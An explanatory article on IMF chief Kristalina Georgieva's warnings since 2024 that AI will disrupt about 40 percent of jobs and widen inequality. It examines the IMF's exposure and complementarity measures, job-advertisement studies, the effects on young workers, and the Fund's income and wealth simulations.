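# Kristalina Georgieva's warnings about AI, jobs and inequality

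## Who Georgieva is and what she has said about AI since 2024

Kristalina Georgieva is a Bulgarian economist who has been Managing Director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 1 October 2019. The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills and monitors the economies of its roughly 190 member countries. In January 2024 Georgieva warned that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide were exposed to artificial intelligence (AI), and that the technology would probably widen inequality. Exposure here means the overlap between the abilities an occupation needs and what AI can do. AI may make exposed workers more productive, or it may replace them. Georgieva has repeated and expanded her warning up to November 2026.

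According to the IMF's *Kristalina Georgieva*, her official biography, she comes from Sofia, where she taught economics before joining the World Bank in 1993. She then moved to Brussels, where the European Commission's *Kristalina Georgieva* lists her as Commissioner for humanitarian aid and crisis response from 2010 to 2014 and Vice President for the budget from 2014 to 2016. She returned to the World Bank as chief executive in 2017 and left for the IMF in 2019. The Fund's Executive Board chose her by consensus for a second five-year term, which began in October 2024. Eastern Mirror's *Kristalina Georgieva to serve second term as IMF Managing Director* notes that she was the only candidate.

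### What the IMF can make governments do

Georgieva can advise every member government but compel very few. In *The Economic Possibilities For My Grandchildren*, a speech at King's College, Cambridge, Georgieva (2024) called the Fund's regular reviews of its members' economies "health checks". Governments must undergo these reviews, usually once a year, but they may ignore the advice.

The IMF has more leverage when it lends, because its loans come with conditions, mostly on budgets, debt and monetary policy. Georgieva runs the staff and chairs the Executive Board, but loan decisions belong to the Board, whose directors represent the member countries. She has the least leverage over rich countries, which are the most exposed to AI but seldom borrow from the IMF. Their finance ministers can agree with her calls for retraining schemes or better unemployment insurance without acting on them.

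### The staff note behind the figures

The 40 percent figure comes from *Gen-AI*, a staff note that the IMF published in January 2024. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) sorted occupations by exposure to AI and applied the result to employment data from 142 countries.

The paper is one of the Fund's Staff Discussion Notes, which it publishes to draw comments and encourage debate. Every note carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, which Georgieva heads. She nonetheless presents the findings as IMF research, as she did in Cambridge, and the press has sometimes gone further. Confino (2024), in *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns*, named her as the report's author, although what she wrote was a blog post about it. The disclaimer is routine and does not weaken the estimate,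 but it does mean that the estimate is the finding of eight economists, which the head of the Fund has chosen to endorse.

Georgieva usually cites several figures together because the staff note divides the world into three country groups. Advanced economies include the United States and the United Kingdom; emerging market economies include Brazil, India and South Africa; and low-income countries are the poorest IMF members, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database* uses only two major groups, advanced economies and "emerging and developing economies", and the staff note splits the second in two. The IMF acknowledges in the database that its two-group division follows no strict criteria and has changed over time.

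Exposure to AI varies widely within these country groups. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that 41 percent of workers in Brazil and 26 percent in India are in highly exposed occupations. India's share equals the average for low-income countries, though India is classed as an emerging market economy.

### The argument of January 2024

Georgieva set out her case on the IMF's blog on 14 January 2024, alongside the staff note. The post by Georgieva (2024), in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, reduces to four premises and a conclusion:

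1. Many jobs are exposed to AI: almost 40 percent worldwide, about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging market economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.
2. Some exposed workers gain and others lose. In advanced economies, roughly half of the exposed jobs may become more productive with AI. In the other half AI may take over key tasks, so that employers hire fewer people and pay them less. In extreme cases the job disappears.
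3. The gains favour high earners and owners of capital. If AI mainly complements well-paid work, high earners' wages will rise disproportionately. Firms that adopt AI will also probably earn higher returns on capital, and those too may favour people with high incomes.
4. Poorer countries are less ready. They lack the infrastructure and the skilled workers to put AI to use, so the gap between nations could grow as well.
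5. AI will therefore likely worsen overall inequality "in most scenarios", unless governments protect and retrain the workers who lose out.

The link from disruption to inequality depends on the third premise, which is about who collects the gains. The first two premises alone are compatible with falling inequality, since the losers might be mostly well-paid people. The staff note found that the jobs at risk of displacement were spread fairly evenly across income levels, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which hit the middle hardest. Georgieva stated the half of the third premise that concerns wages as an "if". The premise rests on model simulations, whereas the exposure shares come from employment data.

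She also wrote that the net effect was "difficult to foresee", and she mentioned research in which AI helped less experienced workers improve faster than others, which would narrow pay gaps. She expected younger workers to find it easier to exploit the technology and older ones to struggle, though her emphasis on this point later changed completely.

### Davos, Cambridge and Zurich, 2024

That same week, before leaving for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Georgieva told the news agency AFP that AI was "a little scary" but also "a tremendous opportunity for everyone". She added that the more skilled jobs a country has, the greater the impact. eNCA carried the interview under the title *IMF chief says AI holds risks, 'tremendous opportunity' for global economy*.

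In Davos, Georgieva named three risks, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. She repeated two from the blog, that countries were unprepared and that inequality would rise without social protection, and added a third, disinformation. Among the benefits, she put productivity first. She expected the world economy to grow by about 3 percent a year, against an average of 3.8 percent in the decade before the pandemic, and hoped that AI could make up some of the difference. She said low-income countries were the least exposed to AI because they had few jobs that consist of mental work, which spared them some disruption but might also mean "an opportunity lost". In her view, the widening gap between rich and poor countries undermined security for everyone.

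In her Cambridge lecture of 14 March 2024, Georgieva discussed AI in the context of long-term economic growth. She took her title from a 1930 essay in which John Maynard Keynes, one of the IMF's founders, predicted that living standards would rise as much as eightfold in a hundred years. She said Keynes was about right on growth but too optimistic about how widely people would share it. She then presented two scenarios from IMF staff for the next century, a modest one in which living standards double and an ambitious one in which they rise ninefold. She argued that the world could not reach the ambitious one without a fairer economy. Her January blog had treated inequality as a side effect of AI, and in the lecture she also treated it as an obstacle to growth.

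"We want AI to reduce inequality, not increase it," she told the audience. She was stating a goal, and she did not withdraw the January forecast, which pointed to higher inequality. She also called for global principles, or "guardrails", for the responsible use of AI, and gave deepfakes and disinformation as examples of what to avoid.

At an event in Zurich in May 2024, Georgieva said that AI would hit the labour market like a "tsunami", an image that has followed her since, and that there was "very little time" to get people and businesses ready. Her argument was familiar (higher productivity if countries managed AI well, more misinformation and inequality if they did not), but Confino thought she sounded more worried than in January. The metaphor fits her argument imperfectly, because a tsunami benefits no one, while by her own account half of the exposed workers in advanced economies stand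 to gain.

### What was new by 2026

Georgieva repeated her two main estimates, 40 percent for the world and 60 percent for advanced economies, at Davos in January 2026 and again that October in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva 2026), a blog post published during the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. The post still linked the 40 percent to the staff note of January 2024, so the estimate predates nearly three years of progress in AI.

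According to a Daily Trust article republished by allAfrica (2026), Georgieva told a Bangkok panel that AI could affect 23 percent of jobs in low-income countries, instead of the 26 percent she used to give. She reportedly cited IMF estimates for the new figure, but the article does not name the study they come from. The article also attributes the low share to slow adoption of AI, but her explanation at Davos in 2024 was the correct one, because the staff note measures exposure by the kinds of jobs people hold, whether or not anyone has adopted AI yet.

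Her account of who was most at risk changed far more. In January 2024 she saw the young as likely beneficiaries. Two years later, as Fortune reported from Davos, she said that AI was removing the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, making it harder for young people to get a good start. She also expected a squeeze on the middle class, as pay rose at the top and workers whose jobs AI did not improve fell behind. In Bangkok she judged the net effect on employment positive so far but worried about the quality of the new jobs, many of them in low-paid services. "I don't think any young person wants to be a barista" as a career, she said (Fore, 2026, *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*). The two positions can both be true, since a young person with a job may well learn AI tools faster than an older colleague, while a young person without one finds fewer openings. The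 January 2024 post made only the first of these points.

Georgieva's warnings later extended to tax revenue. On 12 October 2026 she called AI "a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", and warned that it could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Wee (2026), in *El FMI advirtió que la IA podría alterar el 40%*, listed tax systems and education alongside labour markets as areas at risk. Governments raise much of their money from wages. If production relies more on machines and less on people, revenue may fall just when displaced workers need support. This complicates the 2024 conclusion that governments could avoid the harm by acting, because by 2026 she was warning that they might have less money to act with.

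By 2026, financial stability, which was absent from Georgieva's 2024 argument, had become a leading concern. Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026) reported that in August she described the world economy as a "tug of war" between an energy shock from the Middle East and an investment boom in AI, and named financial stability among the "significant unknowns" about the technology. In her October post, she explained that the big cloud computing companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds had risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. These companies invest in AI developers, which in turn buy computing capacity from them. If AI earnings disappoint, losses could spread between the cloud companies and the developers, and also across borders, because investors in many countries hold AI shares. Georgieva added that a large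 AI-assisted cyberattack on payments or bank deposits could itself set off a panic.

That post puts stability first among her three principles for policymakers, followed by adoption of AI and support for workers. Stability is closer to the IMF's usual work than job training is, and stability and support for workers may also conflict. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik told Reuters that month that the world may face a jobs crisis if AI delivers its productivity gains and a financial crisis if it does not, as reported in AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

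By then Georgieva was also talking about the safety of AI itself. "We don't know how to make it safe," she had said at Davos in January, when she called unregulated, market-driven deployment her "biggest worry". In Bangkok on 16 October she compared AI development to a Formula 1 race without barriers, in which a car might fly off the track and kill spectators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied on the same panel that the race was at night and the cars might have no brakes (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*).

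Georgieva favored self-regulation by the industry, with input from society and the main AI-producing countries, because she thought governments were badly placed to oversee a field that changes so fast. Clark, an industry executive, wanted firmer rules than she did and opposed making safety testing completely voluntary. That contrast is odd given what she had said in January. Erin Browne, a US Treasury undersecretary quoted by AsiaOne, by contrast found the IMF too fixated on risks and wanted it to give more weight to opportunities such as AI.

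TMTPost's *国际货币基金组织总裁：秋季年会达成三项核心共识* (2026) reports that Georgieva closed the meetings on 17 October by warning against reliance on a single engine of growth, and said that countries outside the AI supply chain were falling further behind. On 19 November, she told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that 2026 was the first year in which AI had tangibly affected global growth, and urged countries to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labour markets and workers. She had described AI as a slow-moving tsunami in October, but now called it "the fastest transformation in the history of humanity". MercoPress' *IMF’s Georgieva at APEC* (2026) reports that she singled out risks to financial stability and cybersecurity, and does not mention inequality, the conclusion of her argument in 2024.

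## What "40 percent of jobs exposed" means, and what has happened to those jobs

To reach the 40 percent figure, IMF economists took an existing score of how far each occupation overlaps with what AI can do and paired it with a second score for how likely society is to keep a human in the job. They then sorted occupations as high or low on each score and counted the workers in each group. They did not measure whether anyone had lost work.

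### Scoring an occupation

Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), created the exposure score, which they call AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE). They started from 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure to AI, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

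AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Here A is the exposure of an ability, L is how common that ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is there. L and I come from O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations. Jobs involving mostly mental work tend to score high, and manual jobs tend to score low.

*Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), added a measure of complementarity, θ (theta), to separate the workers AI might help from those it might replace. From O*NET's 57 descriptions of working conditions, they picked 11 that might make a society reluctant or unable to leave the work to AI alone, including public speaking, responsibility for other people's health, working outdoors and the consequences of a mistake. They added the amount of training a job requires, grouped everything into six components and took the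 simple average. On a scale from 0 to 1, θ runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. They acknowledge that choosing what to include was a matter of judgement.

Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI, but they differ on θ. Advances in text analysis expose judges, but few societies would let unsupervised AI hand down rulings, so AI is more likely to speed up their work than to replace them. There are far fewer barriers to automating clerical work. Telemarketers score about as high on exposure as lawyers, but software can easily take over tasks such as describing a product or recording a customer's details.

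Pizzinelli and colleagues also merged the two scores into one:

adjusted exposure = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

θmin is the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31. Take two invented occupations, a permit clerk with a θ of 0.36 and a safety inspector with a θ of 0.71, and give both an exposure of 0.80. The clerk's adjusted score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76, and the inspector's is 0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.48. Both jobs overlap equally with AI, but the clerk runs the greater risk of replacement. (The annex of the 2024 staff note prints this formula with a bracket missing. Taken literally, that version would put the inspector's exposure slightly below zero.)

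The 40 percent figure includes everyone whose occupation is above the median for exposure. It does not use the adjusted score, and θ only divides those workers into two groups.

### Counting the workers

Cazzaniga and colleagues based the count on employment data that sort workers into 72 broad occupational groups. Their annex lists 125 countries for the comparison of country groups, fewer than the 142 given in the note's main text. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares.

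| Country group | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | All exposed | Low-complementarity part of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% | 55% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% | 69% |

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but a larger share of those jobs are the kind that AI may replace, because professionals and managers, who make up most of the high-complementarity group, are scarcer there. Even so, a third of all workers in rich countries are in the vulnerable group, compared with fewer than a fifth in the poorest countries.

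Exposure varies widely around these averages, from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income ones. The low-income average is also less settled than the other two. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a later IMF staff note (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), puts it at 28 percent and credits the 2024 note.

### Why 40 percent is not a forecast

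The economists split occupations at the median level of exposure, so about half of occupations count as highly exposed by definition. The 40 percent is the share of the world's workers in that half. It is below 50 largely because so many people in poorer countries farm or do other manual work. The figure would stay the same even if AI became twice as capable at everything, because the ranking of occupations would not change.

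Pizzinelli and four colleagues had warned that the exposure index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers, and they thought it imprudent to attempt one while AI was changing so fast. Three months later, all five co-wrote the staff note with three others, and its executive summary gave such a figure. The numbers are more reliable as a comparison between rich and poor countries than as a count of jobs that AI will change.

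One weakness of the comparison is that its method assumes an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) tested that assumption with surveys of what workers do. It puts exposure in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below the level in high-income ones, largely because people with the same job title do different work. An accountant in a poor country may, for instance, spend less of the day at a computer. The staff note therefore probably understates the gap between rich and poor countries. The method also assumes that tasks stay fixed, but the same surveys show that exposure in high-income countries has been rising, mainly because the work within occupations has changed.

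The index also leaves out AI combined with robots, which is one reason dishwashers count as barely exposed. θ depends on what people will accept from a machine, which may change as AI becomes more accurate. Cazzaniga and colleagues give the example of countries with few doctors, where patients might welcome a consultation with AI.

Even the exposure rating of a single occupation can differ between papers. The staff note lists surgeons among the highly exposed, while the working paper whose method it uses puts them in the low-exposure half.

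Other researchers define exposure differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues describe one approach that counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond scored every task in an occupation by how easily AI could automate it. An occupation is a candidate for automation if all its tasks score high. If the average score is low but the scores vary widely, it is a candidate for "augmentation", in which AI takes some tasks and the worker keeps the rest. Most of these measures rank occupations much as the IMF's does, but when Pizzinelli and colleagues rebuilt Briggs and Kodnani's measure from its published description, it correlated negatively with the IMF's.

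*Disruption without Dividend* (2026), a joint study of 135 economies by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, agrees with the IMF that developing economies are less exposed to automation, but finds their potential for augmentation comparable to that of rich countries. The IMF, by contrast, estimates that AI is likely to support 27 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 8 percent in low-income countries, though the two sets of estimates measure related but different things. If the ILO and the World Bank are right, poor countries have more to gain than the IMF's figures imply, although they may see the disruption first because many workers lack good digital access.

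### From "exposed" to "eliminated"

Georgieva has not always kept to these limits. In January 2024 she wrote that jobs were exposed, but at Davos two years later she said she expected the same shares of jobs to be "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed" over the next years. The staff note contains no such prediction about what will happen to particular jobs. Her October 2026 blog post went back to "exposed", but the stronger version had already spread, and Fore reported as an IMF estimate that around 40 percent of jobs "will be augmented, downgraded, or eliminated".

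Her claim about "one in 10 jobs" went through a similar change. It comes from Jaumotte and colleagues, who searched millions of online job advertisements in six countries for new skills, defined as those employers hardly ever asked for in 2010 and 2011. About one in 10 advertisements in advanced economies listed at least one new skill. Many of these skills, such as social media marketing and remote health care, have nothing to do with AI. Even in the United States, AI skills appeared in just under 5 percent of advertisements by 2025.

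On 14 January, in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, Georgieva (2026) correctly reported this as one in 10 job postings. Nine days later in Davos, in a passage about AI, she said that "one in 10 jobs is already enhanced". In October, Kurtenbach reported her as saying that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created.

The slip also affects her conclusions. In Davos she added that people in these enhanced jobs earn more and spend more locally, so total employment seems to rise slightly. In the IMF's own study, Jaumotte and colleagues did find this for new skills in general. In US local labour markets, each extra percentage point of advertisements asking for new skills raised employment by 1.3 percent, and low-skilled workers shared in the gains, probably because better-paid neighbours bought more services. For AI skills alone, they found no gain in overall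 employment, so Georgieva was crediting AI with a benefit that came from other skills.

### Has exposure turned into job loss?

The same study contains the IMF's most direct test of the question. Jaumotte and colleagues followed US local labour markets before and after employers there began asking for AI skills. In exposed occupations with low complementarity, each extra percentage point of demand for AI skills was associated with 6.3 percent lower employment five years later. Demand actually rose by 0.57 points, which corresponds to the 3.6 percent lower employment that Georgieva quoted in her January post. Employment in exposed occupations with high complementarity did not change significantly.

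This supports θ as a measure, because the workers it marks as vulnerable did fare worse. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, since a five-year effect in a study from January 2026 must come from skills that employers were already seeking by 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

For the IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific, IMF staff collected about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, up to April 2026 (Lee 2026, *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*). They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, and allowed for whether the work could be done from home. Before ChatGPT, hiring in the two groups moved almost together. In 2024 and 2025, hiring in the more exposed occupations fell behind by nearly 10 percent, and then the gap stopped growing. Few workers seem to have responded by changing occupation. About 5 percent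 do so in a year, and the economists saw no shift towards less exposed work.

The 10 percent is a relative figure. 林承志 (2026) reports in *IMF談亞洲徵才* that Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who presented the study in Bangkok, compared jobs such as coding with jobs that depend on dealing with people. In her October post, Georgieva wrote only that employer demand "declined about 10 percent" in highly exposed occupations, which a reader could easily take for an absolute fall.

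A larger study points the same way. Shu Yu of the World Bank and Xianguo Huang of AMRO, a body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, analysed 555 million job advertisements from 84 countries between early 2021 and mid-2025. In high-income countries, advertisements for occupations that AI could most easily replace fell by 5.8 percent relative to others after ChatGPT came out. Yu and Huang allowed for the possibility that some occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. This check matters because central banks were raising rates sharply at the time, and technology firms were cutting staff partly for that reason.

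Job advertisements measure hiring, however, and total employment can hold steady while hiring falls. An employer who needs fewer clerks can stop replacing those who leave, so existing staff keep their jobs and the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

### Young workers

That would explain why the clearest signs of harm are among people starting their careers. Jaumotte and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent, relative to other workers, since the release of ChatGPT. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also found that US firms that had adopted generative AI did less entry-level hiring. Young workers are more likely than older ones to hold exposed jobs with low complementarity,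 and those jobs have traditionally led to better ones.

Evidence from France looks more positive. Aghion and others (2025) found that French firms that adopt AI are more likely to expand hiring, across different types of workers. Jaumotte and colleagues reply that these firms may be growing at the expense of competitors, whose job losses a study of adopters would miss. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the losses outweigh the gains, and the French and American findings could each be correct for their own country.

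In Singapore, the share of university graduates who found full-time work fell from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025, according to figures that Fore cites. President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who was on stage with Georgieva in Bangkok, said that demand for graduates in their first jobs was falling. The figures alone don't show whether the drop was due to AI, an ordinary slowdown in hiring, or something else.

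### What Georgieva says about jobs now

In October 2026 Georgieva made several statements about AI and employment that are hard to reconcile. On 12 October she said young people entering the labour market were the ones to worry about "first and foremost". At the same event she told her audience to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people", saying it was only shifting that demand. On 15 October she wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", in the same post that reported the 10 percent decline in Asia. On 16 October she called the net impact positive.

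Most of this is consistent if by "the job market" she means total employment, which can stay the same while hiring falls for some occupations and age groups. Taken literally, though, "no apparent impact" contradicts the IMF's own Asian study, and "positive" goes further than the January note, which found no overall employment gain from AI skills.

She also said that the shift in demand might become a fall: "That may not be the case in the future." Yu and Huang found that the effect in high-income countries was growing up to mid-2025, but the gap the IMF found in Asia had levelled off by April 2026. According to Lee, the IMF noted that this gap opened at about the time AI could handle tasks that take a person an hour, and did not widen once AI could handle tasks that take a day. That counts against the expectation that job losses will rise in step with AI's abilities, but the record is short,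 and companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

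## Why she expects wider inequality within countries

Georgieva's warnings of rising inequality could refer to wages, total income or wealth. Total income adds state benefits and capital income (such as dividends, interest and rent) to wages, while wealth is what people own, such as homes, shares and pension savings. Inequality can rise in one of these and fall in another. If AI cuts a well-paid manager's salary by £5,000 but adds £8,000 to the income from her shares, wages become slightly more equal while income and wealth become less equal. The IMF's simulations show a similar pattern, and they support her forecast much better for wealth than for wages.

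Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. If one of two workers earns £20,000 and the other £40,000, the Gini for their wages is about 17. Another useful measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. A fall in the labour share tends to raise inequality, because a minority of people own most of the capital.

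### Who holds the jobs that AI helps

Cazzaniga and colleagues ranked workers by earnings in the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Jobs exposed to AI with low complementarity, which AI is more likely to take over, make up a similar share of employment at every level of pay, though the share rises slightly with pay in the emerging markets. Exposed jobs with high complementarity, where people are likely to stay in charge, are concentrated among the highest earners. In India, and to a lesser extent in the United States, complementarity keeps rising across the whole pay scale, while in the United Kingdom it levels off.

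The risk of replacement is therefore spread more widely than the likely gains. Graduates are better placed to gain because they hold more of the exposed jobs, especially those that AI is likely to support. Women are more exposed than men in most of the six countries, but their exposed jobs are split about equally between those AI is likely to support and those it could replace.

The two kinds of exposed job, taken together, are much more common among higher earners. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, who had all worked on the staff note, develop its inequality model in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025) and measure exposure among 28,588 British employees. They counted only the most exposed occupations that together make up 30 percent of hours worked, a stricter threshold than the one behind the 40 percent figure. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile were in such an occupation,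 compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Exposure to the older automation of routine tasks fell with income, from nearly half of the lowest-paid workers to fewer than a fifth of the highest-paid.

The main reason to think Georgieva could be wrong about wages is that AI could narrow the pay gap. If it mostly replaces the people it affects, it will reduce high salaries the most. For the gap to widen, AI has to help well-paid workers more than it takes work from them.

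### Who manages to change occupation

Workers in threatened jobs may also move to better ones. To see who does, Cazzaniga and colleagues used surveys in Brazil and the United Kingdom that follow the same households for five quarters. They found that changing occupation is common. In Brazil, about 44 percent of graduates do so in a typical year, compared with 38 percent of workers without a degree. In the United Kingdom, the figures are about 30 and 27 percent.

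The larger difference between graduates and other workers is in the jobs they move to. More than a third of graduates who left low-complementarity jobs moved into high-complementarity ones, and workers without a degree were less likely to make that move. In both countries, the move was associated with higher wages. Brazilians who moved from exposed occupations to less exposed ones tended to take a cut in hourly pay.

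Graduates mostly make the upward move in their twenties and thirties and have usually settled by their late thirties to early fifties. Workers aged 55 and over who lose a job are less likely than younger ones to be employed a year later. Older people who had worked in high-complementarity occupations also return to them less often than mid-career workers. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest several reasons, including outdated skills, family ties to a place and employers' reluctance to train someone close to retirement.

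These surveys record which workers moved into better jobs when lower-level jobs were still available. The staff note warned that young graduates could find it harder to move up if AI reduced the number of clerical and similar jobs.

### How the IMF simulated the effect on incomes

The staff note uses a model of the British economy to test which force is stronger. People in the model differ in their skills and assets, and AI affects their incomes in three ways. It takes over tasks that people used to do (displacement), shifts demand towards occupations where people and AI work well together (complementarity), and makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for labour in general.

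The equation for wages that Rockall and colleagues published shows how the channels combine:

wage = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

Each percentile of the income scale counts as a separate group of workers. α is the share of the group's tasks that machines and software perform, η is the group's weight in the economy, Y is total output and l is the amount of labour in the group. Suppose AI raises α from 0.30 to 0.40. The group's wage falls by 14 percent, because workers now do 60 percent of the tasks instead of 70. If total output also grows by 10 percent, the loss shrinks to about 6 percent. If η rises by 10 percent as well, the wage instead rises by about 4 percent. But the weights of all groups must add up to one, so a higher η for some groups means a lower η for others, and AI can therefore reduce the pay of workers whose tasks it barely affects.

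Displacement also increases capital income. Firms want more AI capital and supply doesn't fully keep up, so returns and asset prices rise. High earners own most of the assets, so they get most of the gain.

The results depend heavily on two assumptions, neither of which is a finding about AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2014. That fall is an uncertain guide even to the effects of technology, since the staff note links such declines partly to trade, higher profit margins and weaker unions. Once the economists had assumed that owners of capital would receive a larger share of income, the wealthy were almost certain to gain, but the effect on wages was still an open question.

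They ran three scenarios with the same fall in the labour share and compared the economy before and after adoption:

| Scenario | Output | Wage inequality | Total income | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | almost +10% | falls | rises for top earners | rises |
| High complementarity | almost +10% | rises | −2% for low earners, almost +8% at the top | rises |
| High complementarity and high productivity | +16% | rises | +2% for low earners, almost +14% at the top | rises |

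If AI complements labor only weakly, displacement lowers wages at the top, but top earners still gain overall because their investments pay more. If AI complements labor strongly, most of their salaries are protected too. The share of workers at the top who lose out drops from almost 15 percent to less than 5 percent, and demand shifts away from the less complementary work that low earners tend to do.

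The high-productivity scenario is the only one in which everyone gains. It assumes that British workers' productivity grows by almost 1.5 percentage points a year more than it otherwise would during the first ten years. According to the staff note, this is at the lower end of estimates from studies of individual firms. But in October 2026 Georgieva put the possible boost to world growth at about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. The two figures measure different things, but hers is only a third as large. If hers is the better guide, low earners cannot count on growth to make up for what they lose to AI.

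The simulations suggest that in emerging markets where inequality is already high, AI widens wealth gaps more. It may also narrow wage gaps more, because the workers exposed to it are concentrated among the well paid. Both effects are weaker where exposure is low.

### Is "in most scenarios" a fair summary?

Two more simulations, in an annex to the staff note, separate displacement from complementarity. In one, AI displaces all workers equally but complements high earners most, and inequality of both labour income and wealth rises. In the other, displacement increases with income, as it does in the British data, and there is no complementarity. Income grows most at the bottom. Investment gains at the top don't make up for the weaker wages there, so income inequality falls.

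Georgieva's phrase "most scenarios" is defensible as a count. Wealth inequality rises in all three main scenarios and wage inequality in two of them, and the annex adds one case on each side. But the economists chose these scenarios to show how the model works, and they attached no probabilities to them. They could have changed the count by adding another run with low complementarity. The count therefore doesn't show that wider inequality is the most likely outcome, although readers could easily take her sentence that way.

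She also wrote of "overall inequality", which covers both wealth and wages. Wealth inequality rises in all the main scenarios, but the result for wages depends on a single assumption. The staff note is worded more carefully: inequality in labour income "may increase" if AI strongly complements high earners.

### What the 2025 follow-up changed

Rockall and colleagues reran the analysis in more detail, and their results further weaken the case on wages. They also simulated the earlier wave of automation for comparison. Changes in the Gini coefficients and the labour share are in percentage points.

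| | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI, no complementarity | AI, with complementarity | AI, firms decide how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Labour share | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Wage inequality falls in every AI simulation, including the one with complementarity, a case in which it rose in the staff note. The fall in that case is only 0.22 points, which would narrow the gap between the two workers earning £20,000 and £40,000 by less than £300. Rockall and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The most likely explanation is that they assumed a weaker boost to demand for high-complementarity work, because the size of that boost determines whether wage inequality rises or falls in the staff note.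 Adding a general rise in productivity left everyone better off but did not change either Gini result.

The last column comes from a version in which firms adopt AI only where it saves more than it costs. Replacing expensive workers saves the most, so firms adopt far more AI than in the other versions. Wages fall at the top and rise at the bottom, and the wealth Gini rises by nearly twice as much. Here the fall in the labour share is a result of the model, but it depends on the assumption that the cost of AI drops by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2014.

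Output in this version also grows by a fifth while the average wage stays flat, which makes it the clearest example of income shifting from labour to capital. That is a more serious warning than a wider pay gap would be, and it fits what Georgieva said in October 2026 better than the staff note does.

When Rockall and colleagues applied the model to automation, it reproduced the change in British wages between 1980 and 2014 fairly well, which is some reason to trust the mechanism. Its main error was for the lowest-paid workers, whose wages held up better than predicted, probably partly because of the minimum wage.

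However, nobody in the model loses a job, changes occupation or finds work in a newly created occupation. Displaced workers stay in their jobs and earn less. The model therefore leaves out the route to inequality that Georgieva now describes, in which AI pushes young people into low-paid services and squeezes the middle class.

If she is right, wage inequality could rise, although it falls in the model. The result would resemble earlier automation more than the evenly spread risk in the staff note. On the Bangkok panel that Kurtenbach covered, Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared the effect on jobs to the opening of world trade, which brought an overall gain while millions lost their livelihoods.

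### Does AI help the least skilled most?

Workplace experiments seem to contradict the idea that AI favours people who are already doing well. The staff note cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), who studied customer support workers using an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose most among the least experienced and least skilled workers, and hardly at all among the best. If this pattern holds widely, AI should narrow pay gaps.

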